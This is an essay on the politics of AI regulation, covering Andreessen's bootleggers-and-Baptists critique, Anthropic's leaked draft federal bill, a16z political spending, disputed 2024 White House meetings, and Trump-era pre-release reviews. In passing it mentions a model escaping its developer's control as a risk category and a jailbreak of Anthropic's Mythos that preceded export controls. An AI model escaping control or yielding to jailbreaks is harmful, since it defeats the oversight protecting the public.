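In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to pursue regulatory capture. Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted he was afraid of what AI was becoming. Sacks also blamed the company for a frenzy of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups.

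Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that SB 53 exempted smaller companies, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. The point about the exemption is strong because anyone can check it against the law. The point about customers is weaker because a company can value start-ups as customers and still not want them as competitors.

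A year later Anthropic faced almost the opposite accusation. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours, but AI companies could pay them as long as payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

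Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which is already before Congress. He argues that the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release, and says it reads as if Anthropic's business interests had won out over its safety concerns. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and that Anthropic promised to revise the text.

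Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, explained that the draft turned existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company would like to see in law. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was not persuaded. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he writes that people circulate a bill to show what they are asking for, and that offering this one as a starting point was a very bad sign.

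If Hashim is right, this looks like an attempt at capture, but not the kind Andreessen predicted. His bootleggers want a barrier that keeps competitors out. This draft would make it hard for the government to block anyone's model, which would help a start-up as much as Anthropic. It is more worrying that companies could choose and pay the people who judge them. Andreessen also describes Baptists as naive people who find out too late what the bootleggers have done with their cause, but here the safety advocates read the text and objected within days.

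The quarrel grew in November, when the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, organised another that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported, in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, that the organisers also cited the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. By 24 November the Center had counted more than 1,000 signatures. Some of the signatories were accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, so not all of them were Baptists. But others had spent years asking for regulation and were now publicly attacking the company that was supposed to profit from their efforts.

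Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei has again called for federal rules on all frontier companies, and that his proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Suspicion of such proposals now extends beyond Andreessen's side of politics. In the left-leaning New Republic, Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

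### What about Andreessen Horowitz?

Andreessen's own firm has at least as much at stake as the people he accuses. It has invested in OpenAI, xAI, the French open-weight developer Mistral and many smaller AI companies. It lobbied against SB 1047, and its founders are now among the largest political donors in the United States. The Latin Times, citing The New York Times, reports that the firm and its two founders have made more than $115 million in federal contributions for the 2026 midterm elections, including money meant to influence cryptocurrency policy.

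Their main vehicle for political spending on AI is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported when the network launched that it would support AI-friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that tracks the network's finances, showed in early December 2026 that it had raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million. Andreessen and Horowitz had given $25 million each, about 62% of the total. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* notes that this $50 million came from them as individuals, not from Andreessen Horowitz. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna had together given another $25 million. An affiliated group, Build American AI,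 doesn't have to name its donors, so the true total may be higher.

The network wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. It spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for Congress who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. According to Citation Needed's figures, that was nearly all of its spending against candidates.

The firm says it speaks for "little tech", the start-ups that can't afford the lawyers and lobbyists of the big companies. This argument is partly right, because compliance has fixed costs, and if fifty states each write their own rules, the burden will be heavier for a company with ten employees than for Google. But the laws the firm fought hardest in California were aimed at very large developers, and it has invested in some of them. It also backs the same political committee as the president of OpenAI, whose chief executive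 had asked for the licence.

Andreessen isn't strictly a bootlegger, because he wants fewer rules, but Yandle's reasoning still applies to him. Yandle writes that regulation burdens some people and relieves others, and so does removing it. Andreessen gives the campaign against AI regulation both a commercial interest to fund it and a moral cause to justify it, namely that building AI is an obligation to our children. He may well be sincere, as Amodei may be.

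### Motives and the dial of progress

None of this can show whether AI is dangerous. Bootleggers made money from Sunday closing whether or not drink was ruining families. Andreessen accepts this, at least in principle, writing that it is not enough to identify the actors and impugn their motives, and that Baptists are sometimes right. Jacobs remarks that Andreessen apparently still finds it necessary to impugn their motives, and soon after this concession Andreessen calls the people who fear extinction a cult.

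Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, offered a more generous explanation soon after the essay came out. He suggested that Andreessen thinks society has only one control for progress, the "Dial of Progress". In this view, turning the dial up lets people build more houses, power stations and AI, while turning it down makes them need permission for everything, and civilisation slowly declines. Someone who believes this will treat any talk of AI risk as an attempt to turn the dial down, and will care less about whether his own arguments are sound than about which way they move it.

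Mowshowitz thinks the theory is partly true. He wants as much progress as possible on almost every other subject, but asks for a careful, narrow exception for extinction risk, because progress is no use to people who are dead. He proposed that people worried about AI campaign harder for housing and energy, and that advocates of progress stop using bad arguments about AI in return. One reader objected that progress in different fields doesn't rise and fall together, since societies had slowed nuclear power and genetic engineering without stopping everything else.

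This explanation is a guess about Andreessen's motives, and he could reject it, but it does explain why the firm fights narrow laws as well as broad ones. If every rule leads to more rules, as he says happened with social media, then a law that applies to only a few companies is dangerous because of what might follow it. This worry about government is reasonable, but it gives him a reason to oppose a safety law even if the danger the law addresses is real.

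## Did the government try to control AI, as Andreessen says?

Andreessen's fear of where rules lead draws on real events. During the pandemic, Biden officials pressed social media companies to remove posts about COVID-19 and vaccines. Two states and several users sued, and in *Murthy v. Missouri* (June 2024) the Supreme Court ruled against them 6–3. The majority held that the plaintiffs had no standing to seek an injunction, because they hadn't shown that officials caused the limits on their posts or were likely to cause more. The Court therefore never decided whether the pressure violated the First Amendment, though the three dissenters thought it probably had. That August Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote to the House Judiciary Committee that senior officials had "repeatedly pressured" his staff for months to censor COVID-19 content, including humour and satire. He called the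 pressure wrong and regretted not speaking out, but said the decisions to remove posts were Meta's own. This history gives Andreessen good reason to suspect that officials would treat AI companies the same way, but it doesn't show that they did.

### The meetings of spring 2024

In May 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz went to Washington to discuss AI with Biden's senior staff. They came away alarmed, and in July they endorsed Donald Trump. Andreessen has given at least four accounts of what officials told them. Fortune reported his July account, from the podcast he hosts with Horowitz, and Inside Analysis transcribed part of what he told Joe Rogan in November. MRC Free Speech America (2026) quotes his December interview with Bari Weiss, and Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* reprints what he told Ross Douthat of The New York Times in January 2025.

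| Account | What Andreessen says officials told him | Whom he identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Own podcast, July 2024 | The government made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era, and would do the same to any maths it thought was leading somewhere bad. He calls this "verbatim". | The White House, but no speaker |
| Joe Rogan, November 2024 | "Don't even start startups." There will be two or three companies, under full government control. | "They" |
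| Bari Weiss, December 2024 | Two or three big companies will live in a "government cocoon", which he says is a paraphrase. He also repeats the physics remark. | Biden officials, but no names |
| Ross Douthat, January 2025 | Two or three large companies, no start-ups, and secrecy for maths or AI if the government needs it. | "Very senior people in the White House", but no names |

The four accounts agree that officials wanted much tighter control of AI, and three include the physics remark. The claim about two or three companies is less consistent. In July 2024 Andreessen complained that Biden's executive order on AI would create "an OPEC of AI", and he wondered whether officials were ignorant or were building a cartel on purpose. It would be odd for him to wonder this if officials had told him the plan in person two months earlier.

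Horowitz's words on the same podcast suggest how the story may have grown. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that White House officials thought they knew start-ups weren't going to matter and that "only a few companies will be able to field big models". That was a common forecast in 2024, because training a leading model was becoming enormously expensive. By November Andreessen was describing a decision instead, saying that officials had said there was no way they would permit start-ups to succeed. An investor in start-ups may well hear a threat when an official tells him they have no chance. It is also possible that the two men held back in July because the same officials might have stayed in office for another four years, although they spoke freely about the physics then.

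Accounts of the physics remark also differ. In Andreessen's "verbatim" version, the official promises that the government will classify any troubling area of maths "and it will end". The version he gave Douthat is conditional. Horowitz told the story in The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026). He said he had argued that regulating models means outlawing maths, because AI is maths. By his account, an official he doesn't name replied, "Yes, we can do that", and said the government had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s.

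Horowitz's version is the mildest and probably the easiest to believe. An official who hears that a policy is impossible because you can't outlaw maths might well answer that the government has made knowledge secret before. That would be historically accurate, since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put strict controls on information about nuclear weapons, although universities went on teaching physics. The answer would not mean that the government planned to do the same with AI, but an AI investor could still reasonably find it chilling.

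Andreessen has also given more than one account of why he turned to Trump. Fortune reports that he called a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains "the final straw". When Rogan asked what you do after a meeting like the one about AI, Andreessen said you endorse Donald Trump. Both accounts can be true, but the second makes a better clip. People shared it again in June 2026, a month after Andreessen had returned to Rogan's show. The exchange dates from at least November 2024, when Power Line (2024), a conservative blog, posted it. The blog's writer watched the whole interview and found it "not at all clear" whether anyone from the administration had laid out such a plan, which he thought improbable.

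### Who can confirm it?

There is no public recording or transcript of the meetings. On the July podcast, the two investors listed Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, among the people they had met, but they didn't attribute the remarks to any of the three. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reports that Andreessen described the staff as young, "radicalized" and "out for blood". That doesn't sound like Zients or Sullivan, but he may have meant more junior people at the meetings.

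Sam Altman ought to have known about the plan, since OpenAI would surely have been one of the two or three companies. When Weiss put the claim to him, he said, "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing." According to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*, he said that OpenAI and other companies had met the administration but that nobody had ever proposed such a plan. He also doubted that Biden's people were competent enough to arrange it. His denial is more credible because he was criticising the administration at the same time. But he wasn't in Andreessen's meetings, and he would be unlikely to admit to discussing a cartel that his company stood to gain from.

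Andreessen has reasons to remember the meetings in the worst light. The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* notes that by the time he spoke to Weiss, he had given at least $4.5 million to committees supporting Trump and was spending about half his time at Mar-a-Lago. The same page discloses that he and his wife were small early investors in The Free Press. This doesn't mean he made the story up. He and his business partner both report hearing something alarming, and their accounts overlap, but they have had plenty of time to discuss them.

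In March 2026 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, revived the quotation about the cocoon and linked it to former Biden officials who now work at Anthropic. The jobs they took later are poor evidence of what the government was planning in 2024.

### What the Biden administration published

Andreessen complained about the executive order that Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and to share the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those as well. The order didn't require a licence, give officials the power to block a release, or limit the number of companies.

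A rule of thumb shows how high the main threshold was. The number of operations needed to train a language model is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and the tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. Llama 3.1, which Meta released with open weights in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters in its largest version and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38% of the threshold. One of the largest open-weight models in the world therefore fell outside the main reporting rule, and a start-up with a few million dollars was nowhere near it.

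Andreessen could answer that the order let the commerce secretary revise the threshold, so a later official could have extended the reporting requirement to smaller companies without asking Congress. The order also relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law meant for national emergencies, and many conservatives thought that was a stretch. These are fair objections to how Biden made policy, but they don't make the reporting requirement a cartel.

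The administration made its clearest statement on open models on 30 July 2024, about two months after the meetings. The order had asked the Commerce Department to study models whose weights are widely available. Raimondo, whom Andreessen and Horowitz say they had met, ran the department. Its report recommended against restricting these models for the time being, and proposed that the government collect evidence about their risks and be ready to act if the evidence changed. If the White House had already decided to end the release of code on the internet, this advice contradicted that decision.

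Ben Buchanan, Biden's former special adviser on AI, defended the general approach to the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025. He argued that safety measures can help a technology spread, as better brakes and signals did for the railways.

Published policy doesn't show what officials hoped to do next. Andreessen told Douthat that they were describing an agenda that would run into a second term, and there was no second term. Officials may have said alarming things in private, as he claims, but his claim that the government had decided on two or three AI companies is hard to reconcile with everything it put in writing.

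### Did officials put pressure on what AI says?

Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee looked for evidence that the government had pressured AI companies as it had social media companies. In December 2024 their staff published *Censorship's Next Frontier*, a report that accused the Biden administration of trying to control AI in order to suppress speech. Its evidence mostly concerned federal grants for tools to detect misinformation and official policy that urged companies to prevent bias and discrimination. The report had much weaker evidence that officials had told a company how its chatbot should answer a political question.

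In March 2025 the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, asking for their communications with the Biden administration. He wanted to know whether officials had coerced or colluded with them to censor lawful speech through AI. The question was reasonable, but asking it meant that the report from three months earlier hadn't answered it. That September, Google's parent company told the committee that Biden officials had pressed it over users' COVID-19 posts that broke none of its rules. This strengthened the case about social media, but it wasn't evidence about chatbots.

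The evidence does support a milder version of the charge. The administration openly asked AI companies to guard against discrimination, and the companies agreed. Because training a model to avoid offence and discrimination can push its politics to the left, this encouragement may have added to the lean that researchers have measured. But the companies had adopted these aims before Biden's order, so it is hard to say how much difference the encouragement made.

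### Trump's rules for AI

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. In July 2025 he signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that threatens reliable AI, and says developers must not deliberately encode partisan judgements in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

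The government is entitled to decide what it buys, and the order says Washington should be reluctant to regulate models that companies sell to others. But companies don't like to train a separate model for each customer, so a condition on federal contracts can change what the public gets. The order also explicitly concerns political content. Anyone who worries about officials shaping what AI may say should worry about this order at least as much as about Biden's, even if they prefer its politics.

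The government went further in its dispute with Anthropic, which wanted guarantees that the Pentagon would not use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. At the end of February 2026, after Anthropic rejected the terms it was offered, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the administration said it would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours and said it had secured the same restrictions in another way.

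In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic sought a rehearing in October, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The California decision matters for Andreessen's argument because a court found that the federal government had punished an AI company for what it said, while *Murthy* produced no such finding against Biden.

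### The return of government review

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said at the time that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, which is close to Andreessen's view. Within a year the center was preparing to review new models before their release, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give it early access.

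Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding ways to break into software. The column's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The White House opposed the company's plan to widen access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to 120. The column also reports a fear that Andreessen ought to share, that officials could use a security review to hold back models they consider "woke".

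Trump was due to sign an order on reviews on 21 May 2026 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). On 2 June he signed a narrower order, which invites companies to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before a wider release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any intention to create mandatory licensing.

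Events soon cast doubt on the word "voluntary". On 12 June Anthropic shut off its newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after the administration placed export controls on them. Masnick (2026), who runs the blog Techdirt, writes that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and that Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had alerted the government. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) gives a six-month timeline that begins with the company's own 19,000-word essay of warnings and ends with the shutdown. Anthropic has since released a newer version, Fable 5.2, to the public.

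OpenAI then limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of American companies at the government's request. In July Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with the administration before going ahead with a release, but he didn't say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Dean Ball, who worked on Trump's AI policy in the White House, called the system a de facto licensing regime. He wrote that its main fault was that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the officials running it.

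This is closer than anything Biden's administration did to what Andreessen says he heard in 2024. Officials were deciding in private, under unpublished rules, which models the public could use, and the few companies with the best models had to negotiate with them. Unlike in his account, though, nobody told start-ups not to bother.

### Is Andreessen inconsistent?

Andreessen has joked about the reversal more than he has argued about it. During the Pentagon dispute he posted that everyone who had favoured "government control of AI" was now against it. In June 2026 he published a long satirical post that, in Coinlive's summary, set exaggerated arguments for regulating AI beside exaggerated arguments against it. By then he was also on Trump's council of science and technology advisers, according to the introduction to his conversation with Girishankar.

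Masnick argues in Techdirt that Andreessen and Horowitz backed Trump to stop the government from shutting down powerful models, that Trump then shut such models down himself, and that neither man has shown any public regret. He takes their silence as a sign that they wanted access more than any particular policy. On the July 2024 podcast, they did spend a good deal of time complaining that Biden and some of his agency heads wouldn't meet them, and describing a three-hour dinner with Trump. But Masnick goes well beyond his evidence when he says they wanted fascism all along. Their silence may also have another explanation, since an adviser who disagrees with a president may prefer to tell him so in private.

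Andreessen's joke about his opponents also deserves an answer. Wiblin (2026), a podcaster who has called for more government oversight of AI for years, asked whether he was a hypocrite for opposing the Pentagon. He thinks the charge is natural but mistaken, and warns that the designation could let the government dictate how private companies operate. Someone can consistently want a law that sets the same safety tests for every leading developer and still object when officials punish one developer for refusing a contract.

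A similar distinction could help Andreessen. Biden's order anticipated dangers that most models of 2023 couldn't cause, whereas Trump's officials were reacting to a model that could already break into software. Horowitz had allowed for this on the podcast in 2024, when he said that things should be regulated once they start happening. Ball similarly says the administration changed its mind because the models have become good enough for the old fears to start coming true.

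But to make this defence, Andreessen would have to accept that a model can be dangerous enough for the government to examine it before release, which many of the people he called a cult were asking for. The defence also wouldn't excuse the secrecy. If officials are going to hold back models, a published standard that any company can read and challenge in court would protect a start-up far better than a phone call from the White House.
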